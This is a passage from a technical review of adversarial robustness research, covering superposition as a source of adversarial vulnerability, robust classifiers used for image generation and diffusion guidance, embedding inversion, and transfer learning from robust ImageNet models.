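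aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all the other features i.

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, with length 1. The sum is called interference.

With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the typical overlap vⱼ · vᵢ has to be about 0.2 in size, positive for some pairs and negative for others. Suppose the size is exactly 0.2 for every pair, and an ordinary image contains three features at strength 0.5. Each shifts the reading of an absent feature by 0.1, so the interference is at most 0.3. The network can learn to treat readings that low as zero.

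An attacker can instead change 99 features by 0.05 each, increasing those whose overlap with the target feature is positive and decreasing those whose overlap is negative. Each change adds only 0.01 to the target's reading, but together they add 0.99, about as much as if the feature were fully present. The whole perturbation has an L2 length of about 0.5, and a perturbation of that length applied to the target feature alone would raise its reading by only 0.5.

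The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, with features in place of pixels. Superposition works on ordinary images because few features occur at once, but the attack creates a combination of features that ordinary images don't contain. Gorton and Lewis add that the false readings from one layer are inputs to the next, where the attacker can exploit overlaps again.

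### Experiments on toy networks

Gorton and Lewis used a network that takes in 100 numbers, one for each feature, compresses them into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct the original 100:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. There are no classes, so an attack means a small change to x that makes the reconstruction as bad as possible.

The amount of superposition depends on sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from an input. When every feature is always present, interference does too much harm and the network leaves out most of them. When features are rare, it represents more than 20. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data in which each feature's chance of being present ranged from 100% down to 10%, then attacked each network with a single gradient step, using an L2 budget of 10% of the average input's length.

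Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposing pairs. In such a pair, raising one feature lowers the reading of the other, and ReLU sets negative readings to zero. This may be why opposing pairs are less vulnerable.

Gorton and Lewis next trained networks on an even mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these robust networks had less superposition than the standard ones. In the pair they examined most closely, the mean interference between features was about twice as high in the standard network as in the robust one. The robust networks also resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

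Sparsity is an imperfect way to control superposition because it changes the data too. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should make a network harder to attack, so superposition's real effect on vulnerability may be larger than they measured. But a network that represents more features also gives an attacker more features to exploit, whether or not those features overlap.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the two. In their test, each input contains some evidence for each of k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to pass the input through m hidden units. Since the right answer can be calculated from the input, they could discard any perturbation that changed it. When m equalled k, the class directions were at right angles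 and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any perturbation size. When they kept m fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily.

They also found that PGD perturbations closely matched the direction their theory predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, in a linear network like theirs, the predicted direction is just the input gradient of the difference between two class scores. A good attack would follow that gradient with or without superposition.

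Their results on attack transfer are more informative. When the features in the data were unrelated, each network arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred to a network trained from another random start. When features tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred. A stronger pattern of co-occurrence led every network to nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. If the feature directions in two networks differ only by a rotation, the overlaps between features are identical, so the same perturbations work on both.

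### Overlapping classes in image classifiers

The last layer of an image classifier has one direction for each class, so the overlap between those directions is easy to measure. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the last one and varied its width. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation changed the scores of the eight classes that were neither the original nor the target. They then compared those changes with the ones predicted from the overlaps.

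| Width of the narrow layer | Clean accuracy | Mean overlap between classes | Correlation with predicted pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

One attack that changed a classification from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as the overlaps predicted. The correlation doesn't require a narrow layer. In networks without one, it rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6.

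A high correlation shows that overlaps determine an attack's side effects on other classes, but not that they made the attack easier. In the widest version, the classes hardly overlapped, yet some attacks with a budget of only 2/255 succeeded, so something other than overlap in the last layer must have made them possible. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

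### Sparse autoencoders on robust networks

Inside the earlier layers of a real network, nobody knows in advance what the features are. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find them. It takes the activations x of one layer, which are the numbers that layer outputs, and turns them into a longer list z in which most entries are zero. It then rebuilds x from that list:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x′ = Σ zᵢ dᵢ.

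Each dᵢ is a learned direction that ideally corresponds to one feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of z. A variant called TopK has no penalty and instead keeps only the k largest entries of z.

Gorton and Lewis applied this to ResNet18s trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They rescaled each network's activations to a common range, then trained TopK autoencoders that kept 8, 16 or 32 entries. For the same number of entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations better. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since a layer that holds fewer features should be easier to reconstruct from a few entries.

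They say they know of no other change that could lower the error, but it could also fall if robust networks keep less information about each image. If a layer's activations vary mainly along a dozen directions, 16 entries can reconstruct them well even if none of the features overlap.

In a further experiment, they counted how many autoencoder features were active for clean and for attacked images.

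| Layer | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

An attack that works through interference should activate many features slightly, and PGD nearly tripled the number of active features in the last stage. But an autoencoder may also activate extra features for any input unlike its training data, so random noise of the same size would have been a useful comparison.

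The most important limit on the ResNet18 results, which Gorton and Lewis stress themselves, is that they could only change robustness and measure superposition, not the reverse. They could do both in a toy network, but nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in a real one. Even if adversarial training does reduce superposition in a ResNet18, the reduction might be a side effect that contributes little to the network's robustness.

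### Contrary results from counting features

If superposition is what makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should always reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues tested this prediction on several kinds of network in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) and found that adversarial training often doesn't reduce superposition.

In toy networks, researchers can count features by adding up the squared weights, because each represented feature contributes about 1. That fails in ordinary networks, where the weights can often be rescaled without changing what the network does. Bereska and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder instead. They calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, and then

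F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ).

F is the effective number of features. Four features with equal shares give F = 4, while one feature with a 97% share and three with 1% each give F = 1.18. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. On toy networks, where this measure can be checked against reference values, the correlation was 0.94.

Adversarial training increased the number of features in small networks trained to tell two classes apart, sometimes doubling it. With ten classes, it often reduced the number, by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the deepest layers had as many as four times more. When Bereska and colleagues cut the network to a quarter of its width, the increase in the deep layers disappeared.

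They propose that a network with spare capacity adds features to defend against attacks, while one without spare capacity has to prune features. This explanation fits the broad pattern, but they also report results it doesn't explain, such as feature counts that rise under weak adversarial training and fall under strong training.

The two groups used different datasets and measures, so it is hard to say how far this contradicts Gorton and Lewis. A penalty of fixed strength removes fewer features when activations are large, so the feature count can depend on the scale of the activations unless researchers rescale them first. Bereska and colleagues advise using their figures for comparisons, not as literal counts. Still, the ResNet-18 results make it doubtful that robust networks look more interpretable simply because they have fewer features.

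### Which features adversarial training drops

Gorton and Lewis did not explain why adversarial training would reduce superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that the network discards its non-robust features and then has fewer to represent.

Elimadi used the same toy network, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, but multiplied 30 of the features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2. The strong features stood for robust ones and the weak features for non-robust ones. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. The network with standard training dropped none at the two highest levels.

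The design of the data largely determines this result. The attack budget was 10% of the average input's length, and nearly all of that length comes from the strong features. With Elimadi's settings, the budget is roughly 0.9 to 1.4, while a weak feature is never larger than 0.2. The attacker could therefore create or erase more than 20 weak features at once, so the network could not read them reliably.

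Dropping the 70 weak features also added very little to the loss. The loss is squared error, so a feature 30 times as large counts 900 times as much. Dropping all 70 added less than a tenth as much error as dropping one strong feature.

The result is not trivial, because the comparison with standard training shows that the weak features were worth keeping when there were no attacks. But they are a poor stand-in for the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, which were informative enough for a network to classify photographs. Elimadi calls the set-up an approximation and notes that networks can be sensitive to the ratio between the two amplitudes. A harder test would weight the loss so that weak features counted as much as strong ones, then vary the size of the weak features to see where the network stops representing them.

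Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels from the range in which adversarial training consistently drops more features. The robust network still had 30 features in 20 hidden units, so adversarial training reduced superposition without removing it.

### Superposition and non-robust features

These papers disagree about how superposition relates to the earlier explanation. Gorton and Lewis's title suggests that superposition replaces non-robust features, but the paper says only that it is at least one cause and may be the main one. In Elimadi's account, non-robust features come from the data, and the network stores them in superposition. Stevinson and colleagues treat superposition as an addition to existing explanations, but they also argue that a feature's robustness depends on how the network represents it. The same feature could be robust in a network that keeps it separate and fragile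 in one where it overlaps with others.

The hardest result for superposition to explain is the fixed-target experiment, in which networks trained on cats perturbed towards "deer" learned to recognise real deer. Features that overlapped with one network's deer features only by chance could not have taught them that. Gorton and Lewis reply that the attacks contain combinations of features that are useful in themselves. This could explain the result only if the features that overlap with "deer" are ones that real deer tend to have.

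Stevinson and colleagues found evidence on both sides of this. In their toy networks, features that often occurred together ended up at right angles, so interference was mostly between features that didn't go together. That would make the fixed-target result harder to explain. In their vision transformers, however, similar classes such as cat and dog had overlapping directions, presumably because they share visual features. A new network could learn something true from a perturbation that used such an overlap.

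Part of the dispute is about definitions. Ilyas and colleagues count any function of the image as a feature, which includes a network's reading for "fur", interference and all. That reading predicts the label, and an attacker may be able to reverse it through the interference, so it can qualify as a useful non-robust feature. It is similar to Goh's mixtures of robust and useless features. The fixed-target experiment showed that such mixtures can't be the whole explanation, and the same reasoning applies to interference between unrelated features.

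Superposition better fits Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which fooled one network but from which other networks learned nothing. If each network arranges some of its features differently, attacks on those arrangements should fail on other networks, as they did in 95% of cases in the toy networks with unrelated features. The two explanations may therefore account for different attacks. Checking whether the examples that Crawford and colleagues classify as bugs rely more on interference than the others do could help test this.

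### Whether real networks use superposition

All of this assumes that real networks pack in features the way toy networks do. Some of the original evidence for this was that single neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers misread this evidence. After some design improvements to InceptionV1, an early image classifier, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, with no change to the network's size or training data. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Lewis, who co-wrote the 2025 superposition paper, is also an author of the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026).

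In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons contribute to a language model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

These findings weaken one argument for superposition, but they concern neurons, and features can overlap elsewhere in a network. In a transformer, each layer reads from and adds to a shared set of numbers called the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. The narrow layer in Stevinson and colleagues' toy network was meant to imitate the residual stream, so clear neurons would not contradict their account.

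Cammarata's percentage also depends on how many weak activations one counts. Weak activations matter a great deal to an attacker because an interference attack works by adding them up. A neuron that clearly detects cars when it is strongly active may still respond weakly to many other things.

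## Generation tests: robust classifiers as image generators and priors

Researchers can generate images with a robust network's gradients without knowing why those gradients look meaningful. This provides a new kind of evidence, because generated images can be scored with standard quality metrics, whereas researchers made most earlier judgements about gradients by looking at them.

### One classifier, several tasks

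In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained ordinary ResNet-50s with an L2 budget and used them for tasks that normally need a specialised image generator. In every task, PGD changes an image to raise a class score or an activation. The tasks differ only in the starting image and the limits on the change.

To make a 224-by-224 picture of a chosen ImageNet class, the steps are:

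1. Shrink the class's training photographs by a factor of four, then compute their average and the covariance of their pixel values.
2. Draw a random image from the Gaussian distribution with that average and covariance, and enlarge it to full size.
3. Take 60 PGD steps of L2 length 1, with an L2 budget of 40, to lower the loss for the chosen class.

A budget of 40, spread evenly, changes each colour value by only about 26 of the 255 steps. The starting image, which comes from the statistics of real photographs, therefore supplies much of the picture's colour and layout.

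Filling in a missing region, known as inpainting, needs one extra term. Santurkar and colleagues replaced a 60-by-60 patch with the image's average colour, then minimised

L(x′, y) + λ · ‖ (x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m) ‖₂.

Here m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the second term penalises changes outside the patch. Some results differed from the original photograph but still looked plausible, and others were clearly wrong.

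A robust classifier can also be used to enlarge a small image. The image is first scaled up crudely, then changed slightly to raise the classifier's score for its class. On photographs shrunk eightfold, this gave a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 21.53 dB, compared with 21.30 dB for standard bicubic interpolation, or about 5% less squared error. The results looked much sharper than the bicubic versions, mainly in the parts that matter for the class.

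They also turned horses into zebras by training a robust classifier on just those two classes and raising the "zebra" score. They turned sketches into animals in the same way. A user could also paint in grass or sky by raising a single activation within a chosen region.

### Scoring the pictures

Two scores are common, and both depend on Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The Inception Score is

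exp( average over x of KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y) ) ),

where p(y | x) is Inception's prediction for one generated image, p(y) is its average prediction over all of them, and KL measures how far the two differ. The score is high when Inception is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. If it were certain about every image and the images covered a thousand classes equally, the score would be 1,000.

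The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones. It takes Inception's internal representation of each image and computes the mean μ and covariance Σ for both sets:

FID = ‖ μ₁ − μ₂ ‖² + tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ ).

A lower score is better. Santurkar and colleagues compared their images with those of two generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to make images by trying to fool another network that separates real images from generated ones.

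| Images | CIFAR-10 Inception Score | ImageNet Inception Score | ImageNet FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 11.2 | 331.9 | – |
| BigGAN | 9.2 | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| WGAN-GP | 8.4 | 11.6 | – |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 | 36.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier beat BigGAN, the best generator of the time, on Inception Score but did far worse on FID. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples. Since attacks transfer between networks, pictures made to raise one classifier's class score will probably also make the Inception network more confident, which raises the Inception Score. The FID is the fairer comparison here.

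### Classifier scores as an energy

There is a way to read a classifier's scores as describing how probable an image is, which would explain why raising them can produce a realistic picture. An energy-based model gives every image a number called its energy, and a lower energy means a more probable image. Grathwohl and colleagues argued in 2020 that every classifier already contains such a model. As Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, set it out, if f(x)ᵧ is the score of class y for image x, we can define

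p(x, y) = exp( f(x)ᵧ ) / Z and E(x) = −log Σᵧ exp( f(x)ᵧ ).

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it is infeasible because that would mean summing over every possible image, but it is the same for all images, so it drops out of the gradient. A change to an image that raises its score for "dog" therefore also makes it more probable as a picture of a dog. Dividing p(x, y) by its total over the classes gives back the usual softmax, so the predictions don't change.

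But ordinary training gives no reason to believe these probabilities. Suppose a two-class network assigns scores of 5 and 2 to one image and 1 and −2 to another. Both images get a 95% probability for the first class, so cross-entropy loss treats them alike. Under the energy interpretation, the first image is about 55 times as probable as the second, even if the first is noise and the second is a photograph.

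To correct this, Grathwohl and colleagues' joint energy-based model (JEM) is trained to raise log p(x) for real images as well as log p(y | x). Training starts from noise and takes gradient steps towards lower energy, adding a little random noise at each step, to find images to which the network wrongly assigns high probability. It then raises the energy of those images and lowers the energy of real ones. Adversarial training also uses gradient steps to find images the network handles badly, but it searches only close to the training images.

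### Training for accuracy, robustness and generation together

Jiang and colleagues compared the energies of real, attacked and generated CIFAR-10 images. Real images had nearly the same energies as attacked images in adversarially trained networks, and as generated images in joint energy-based models (JEMs). The average energy difference between a real image and its attacked version was 10.18 in a standard network, 5.93 in a JEM and 1.46 in an adversarially trained network.

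Their plots use the joint energy of an image and its label, which is the label's score with the sign reversed. An attack tries to lower that score relative to other labels' scores, so a small gap is partly another description of robustness rather than an explanation of it.

Their method, EB-JDAT, tries to bring all three sets of energies together. For each batch, the training program

- generates images from noise, raises their energy and lowers that of the real images, as in a JEM
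- perturbs each real image by up to 8/255 in the direction that raises its energy, then trains the network to close the gap between the two
- trains the network to classify the perturbed images correctly.

The table compares the better of two versions with earlier hybrids on CIFAR-10. JEM++ is a faster and more stable JEM, while JEAT (2021) and WEAT (2024) are attempts to combine adversarial training with energy-based models.

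| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9% | 4.3% | 38.4 |
| JEM++ | 93.7% | 41.1% | 37.1 |
| JEAT | 85.2% | 28.4% | 38.2 |
| WEAT | 83.4% | 49.0% | 30.7 or 177.9 |
| EB-JDAT | 90.4% | 66.3% | 27.4 |

WEAT has two FIDs because the result depends on the starting images. The same network scored 30.7 with its developers' starting images and 177.9 with the ones Jiang and colleagues used for the other methods. The strongest JEM beat EB-JDAT on clean accuracy (96.0%) and FID (17.4), but its robust accuracy was only 29.6%.

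The robust accuracy is high for a network trained without extra images. Nine adversarially trained networks of the same design reached at most 55.5%. Wu and colleagues reported 74.97%, but they used images from a generator. Jiang and colleagues estimate that one method that uses generated images needs about 1,438 hours on a single graphics card, compared with 67 for theirs. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, another version of EB-JDAT had 63.0% clean and 32.4% robust accuracy. Jiang and colleagues did not test their defence against attacks tailored to it, so a better attack might lower these figures.

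An experiment that removed parts of the method from the JEM++-based version suggests where the gains come from.

| Parts used | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying perturbed images only | 89.0% | 63.0% | 173.5 |
| Also closing the energy gap | 89.8% | 64.7% | 42.6 |
| Also modelling generated images | 90.4% | 64.6% | 39.7 |

Most of the improvement in FID came from matching the energies of real images and their attacked versions, before the network had trained on any generated images. This is good evidence that resisting perturbations and generating images are connected. But the energy terms did little for robustness. Without them, the network already had 63.0% robust accuracy, well above the nine comparison networks, although its training became unstable and collapsed at epoch 41. Jiang and colleagues call this version standard adversarial training, so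 the network's lead over other adversarially trained networks must come from another part of their set-up.

### Guiding diffusion and flow models

A robust classifier can also steer a generator that is better at making images. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step t. In classifier guidance, each step also follows the gradient

s · ∇ log p(y | xₜ, t),

where xₜ is the partly denoised image and s sets the strength. This pushes the result towards class y. A larger s gives images that fit the class better but are less varied.

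Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) give several reasons why a standard classifier is a poor guide for diffusion in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*. One is Srinivas and Fleuret's result that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss. Another is that following those gradients for many steps is much like attacking the classifier. The attack may transfer to Inception, the network used to compute FID, and improve the FID without making the images look better.

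An existing robust classifier would not work as a replacement, because it was never trained on half-denoised images. Kawar and colleagues therefore trained one on ImageNet photographs with varying amounts of noise, and attacked each noisy image with up to seven PGD steps and an L2 budget of 0.5. They stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, since a full attack on a very noisy image could overwhelm the network early in training.

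| Guidance | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
| Standard classifier | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
| Robust classifier | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

Precision is the share of generated images that fall among the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall among the generated ones. Nearly all the gain in FID comes from guidance with either classifier, and making the classifier robust improves FID by only another 0.12. Each classifier ran at its best guidance strength, 1 for the robust one and 0.5 for the standard one. Stronger guidance tends to raise precision and lower recall, which may explain some of the difference in these measures between the two classifiers.

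Given the doubts about FID, Kawar and colleagues' survey is more informative than the FID scores. People compared 200 pairs of images. Each pair had one image made with the robust classifier and one made with the standard classifier, from the same noise and for the same class. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier's image, 32.4% favoured the standard one's, and the rest indicated no difference. The preference for the robust classifier was real but modest. The standard classifier had also trained on noisy images, which by itself makes gradients somewhat more meaningful, so the gap might have been wider with a classifier trained only on clean images.

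Classifier-free guidance guides a diffusion model without a classifier by combining the model's predictions with and without the class label. Kawar and colleagues argue that a separate classifier is more flexible, because users can add new classes without retraining the generator.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* applied a robust classifier to flow models, which turn noise into images by following a learned path. Small errors in this path make the images imperfect. But running the model backwards from real photographs gives intermediate points that lead to realistic images. The method trains the classifier to tell these points from those the model reaches running forwards, then uses the classifier's gradient to nudge new images towards the points from the backward runs.

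With five corrections from the adversarially trained classifier, the FID on CIFAR-10 fell from 4.34 to 3.47. Without adversarial training, the classifier's gradients were unstable and extra corrections gave inconsistent results. A score model, which directly learns the direction towards more probable images, did slightly better, reaching 3.45 with one correction and 3.37 with eleven. The larger ImageNet experiment used only the score model.

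### Style transfer

Style transfer repaints a photograph in the style of another picture, such as a painting. The usual method searches for an image whose features in a trained network match the photograph's, and whose correlations between features match the painting's. This works very well with VGG, an older image classifier, but Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021) note in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* that the quality often drops sharply with features from other networks.

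*Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer* (Nakano, 2019), part of the *Distill* discussion of non-robust features, found that style transfer works better with a robust ResNet than with a standard one, even though the robust network was not trained for style transfer. VGG may work for style transfer because it relies less on non-robust features, though its predictions are not much more robust than those of a standard ResNet, with which style transfer fails completely.

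Engstrom and colleagues replied by measuring individual layers instead of predictions. For a layer f, they computed

R(f) = E[ max over x′ near x₁ of ‖ f(x′) − f(x₁) ‖₂ ] / E[ ‖ f(x₁) − f(x₂) ‖₂ ].

Robustness is measured by the largest change that a small perturbation can make to a layer's output, divided by the typical difference between two images. The first few layers of VGG and AlexNet, which the style calculation uses, were almost as robust as those of a robust ResNet. The choice of network for the photograph's content hardly mattered, and a standard ResNet worked well.

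The researchers also tried the style calculation with one layer at a time. With VGG and AlexNet, early layers worked and later, less robust ones failed. With the robust ResNet, even the last layer worked. This pattern fits the idea that style transfer needs robust layers, but the evidence comes from only four networks and from pictures the researchers judged by eye. AlexNet also complicates the idea slightly, because it is more robust than VGG but left checkerboard patterns in the pictures.

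### Recovering text from its embedding

Most of this research is about images, but Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, tested whether robust text encoders are also easier to invert. They used CLIP, which turns images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings, with matching pairs close together. They fine-tuned its text encoder so that changing one character in a sentence would barely move the sentence's embedding. During training, the attack tries up to 50 positions in the sentence, picks the most damaging one, and then tries up to 50 characters there. The attack may not create a new English word, since that could change the meaning.

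To invert an embedding, they started from random word pieces and used a gradient-based search to find text whose embedding matched it. The table gives results for 100 image captions. Similarity is the cosine between the two embeddings, and word recall is the percentage of the original words that the search recovered.

| CLIP model | Encoder | Similarity | Word recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
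| ViT-L/14 | Standard | 0.89 | 34.4 | 8.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | Robust | 0.95 | 46.4 | 12.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | Standard | 0.86 | 33.5 | 8.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | Robust | 0.93 | 49.0 | 13.7 |
| ViT-g/14 | Standard | 0.94 | 43.7 | 5.6 |
| ViT-g/14 | Robust | 0.96 | 54.8 | 12.2 |

BLEU, which also takes word order into account, stayed low throughout. The text recovered from the robust encoders contained more of the original words but rarely reproduced the whole sentence.

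With a standard image network, the search finds a nearly perfect match that looks nothing like the target, but with the standard text encoders, it found a worse match. A program can't make invisible changes to text as it can to pixels, so some of the gain may come from an easier search rather than a more readable embedding. In the largest model, though, the two encoders' matches were almost equally close, and word recall still rose by 11 points.

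### Robust networks as a measure of distance

A counterfactual image shows how an image would have to change for a classifier to label it differently, for example how a cat would have to look to be classified as a dog. Finding one means minimising both the change to the image and the classifier's loss for the new class. An attacker solves the same problem, so the result depends on the measure of change. Using pixel distance often produces an adversarial example.

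The method in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* measures change by the activations of a robust ResNet-50. The classifier that it explains is a standard one. It works inside an image generator and has two phases:

1. Join the original image to a real example of the new class by a chain of generated images, then adjust the images in between so that the robust network's activations change as little as possible along the chain.
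2. Release the far end of the chain and pull it towards the original, while keeping the classifier's answer at the new class.

The chains were smooth when the first phase used the robust network, but with a standard ResNet-50 they contained fading and sudden jumps between classes.

They scored the finished images with the usual FID and a version based on a robust Inception network. On animal faces, an earlier method called REVISE scored 18.5 on the usual FID and 50.1 on the robust one. The best of the earlier methods scored 12.7 and 28.3, and the new one scored 8.3 and 9.1. The usual FID did not capture much of what was wrong with the earlier methods' images.

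Part of the new method's lead may come from starting with a real example of the new class, while the older methods start only from the original image. Scores from a robust network may also be higher for images made with a robust network, even though the researchers used different networks to make and score the images.

### Pictures from CLIP without robust training

The main challenge to the idea that generation needs a robust network comes from Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*. They made pictures from text descriptions using ordinary CLIP models, without any adversarial training or any training to generate images. Their change was to the search. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, they wrote the image as a sum of layers at every resolution from 1×1 to 224×224,

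I = ½ + ½ · tanh( Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ) ),

and adjusted all the layers Pᵣ at once so that the image's embedding moved towards that of the text. The tanh function keeps the pixel values within the valid range.

This helps because, in a layer with one number for each 16-by-16 block of pixels, each number's gradient is roughly the sum of 256 pixel gradients. Gradients that look like noise mostly cancel in that sum, while gradients that agree across the block add up to a large step for the whole block. The search therefore favours broad shapes over the fine patterns that attacks usually exploit.

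At each of 100 steps, the program also averages the gradient over 32 copies of the image, each randomly shifted by up to 56 pixels and with noise added. Fort and Whitaker compared versions of the method on one description. Adjusting the pixels directly gave a noise-like pattern. Adding the shifts, the noise and two more CLIP models gave some structure, and adding the layers gave a coherent picture. They report that the method needs both the layers and the shifted copies, but only one CLIP model.

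The same search could fill in a missing part of a photograph, transfer a style, and recover the main content of an image from its 512-number embedding. The quality varied between runs and descriptions, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. Fort and Whitaker judged the pictures by eye and gave no FID or Inception Score, so we can't say how the pictures compare with those from a robust classifier.

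The results still show that recognisable pictures can come from a classifier-like network without robust training. They also suggest that when a search on a standard network ended in noise in the earlier inversion experiments, the network may still have held the information needed for a picture, since noise and pictures can both match the same embedding. Robust training affects which of the two a plain search finds.

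Fort and Whitaker's search adds its own rules about what images look like, as feature visualisation on standard networks does. It also averages over noisy copies, which resembles randomized smoothing, so the function it maximizes may be more robust than CLIP itself, although they didn't measure this. Running the same search on standard and robust versions of one CLIP model, and removing the search's parts one at a time, would show how far the search can replace robust training.

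A robust network used for image generation may need very little robustness. In *MAGIC*, Rouhsedaghat, Kuo and colleagues (2023) edited photographs with a classifier trained at an L2 budget of 0.05, one sixtieth of what Santurkar and colleagues used for ImageNet. They report that this classifier was as accurate as a standard one but had more structured gradients, and that strongly robust classifiers tended to lose fine edges and details. Aggarwal and colleagues likewise found that small budgets are enough to align gradients. But MAGIC also uses several image priors and a second network that compares small patches with the original, so the classifier is only part of the reason its pictures look good.

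### What quality scores leave out

A high Inception Score doesn't show that a network recognises things well. The ImageNet network with the record score of 259.0 classified only about 45% of real photographs correctly. FID doesn't measure recognition either. It compares two sets of images, so it can't show whether their realism came from the classifier, the starting images, a separate generator or the rules of the search.

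The scores also don't show which parts of an image a classifier relies on. When Santurkar and colleagues trained their horse-and-zebra classifier with an L∞ budget instead of an L2 one, it failed to turn zebras into horses. The classifier had apparently learned to associate horses with blue sky. If most of the horses in the training photographs stand under blue skies, a generator that always draws them that way could still get a good FID, so the researchers learned more about the classifier from the failed edit than they could have from a score.

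## Transfer benchmarks: robust models as starting points for new tasks

Transfer learning means reusing a model trained on one task as the starting point for another. Someone who wants to identify aircraft from a few thousand photographs usually starts with a network already trained on ImageNet, because its representation is useful for many kinds of pictures.

Researchers usually transfer a network to a new task in one of two ways. In fixed-feature transfer, they keep the network's weights fixed and train only a new last layer, which predicts the new classes from the old representation. In full-network transfer, they start from the old weights and update all of them by training on the new task. This takes more computation but usually gives higher accuracy.

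Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that robust networks are often better starting points for new tasks than standard networks, even though they are less accurate on ImageNet. This was unexpected because earlier work had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to transfer better.

### Twelve classification tasks

Salman and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and two wider ResNet-50s on ImageNet, using both standard training and adversarial training with L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. They released the networks, and Gorton and Lewis later trained sparse autoencoders on some of them. For each new task, the table compares the best standard network with the best robust one, averaged over ten runs.

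| New task | Last layer only: standard | Last layer only: robust | Whole network: standard | Whole network: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Cars | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Birds | 48.4% | 50.8% | 75.9% | 76.4% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Scenes | 56.0% | 58.8% | 63.9% | 65.0% |
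| Objects (Caltech-101) | 90.0% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 95.7% |
| Objects (Caltech-256) | 82.9% | 85.2% | 86.5% | 87.9% |
| Textures | 70.3% | 70.4% | 76.1% | 77.1% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Pets | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

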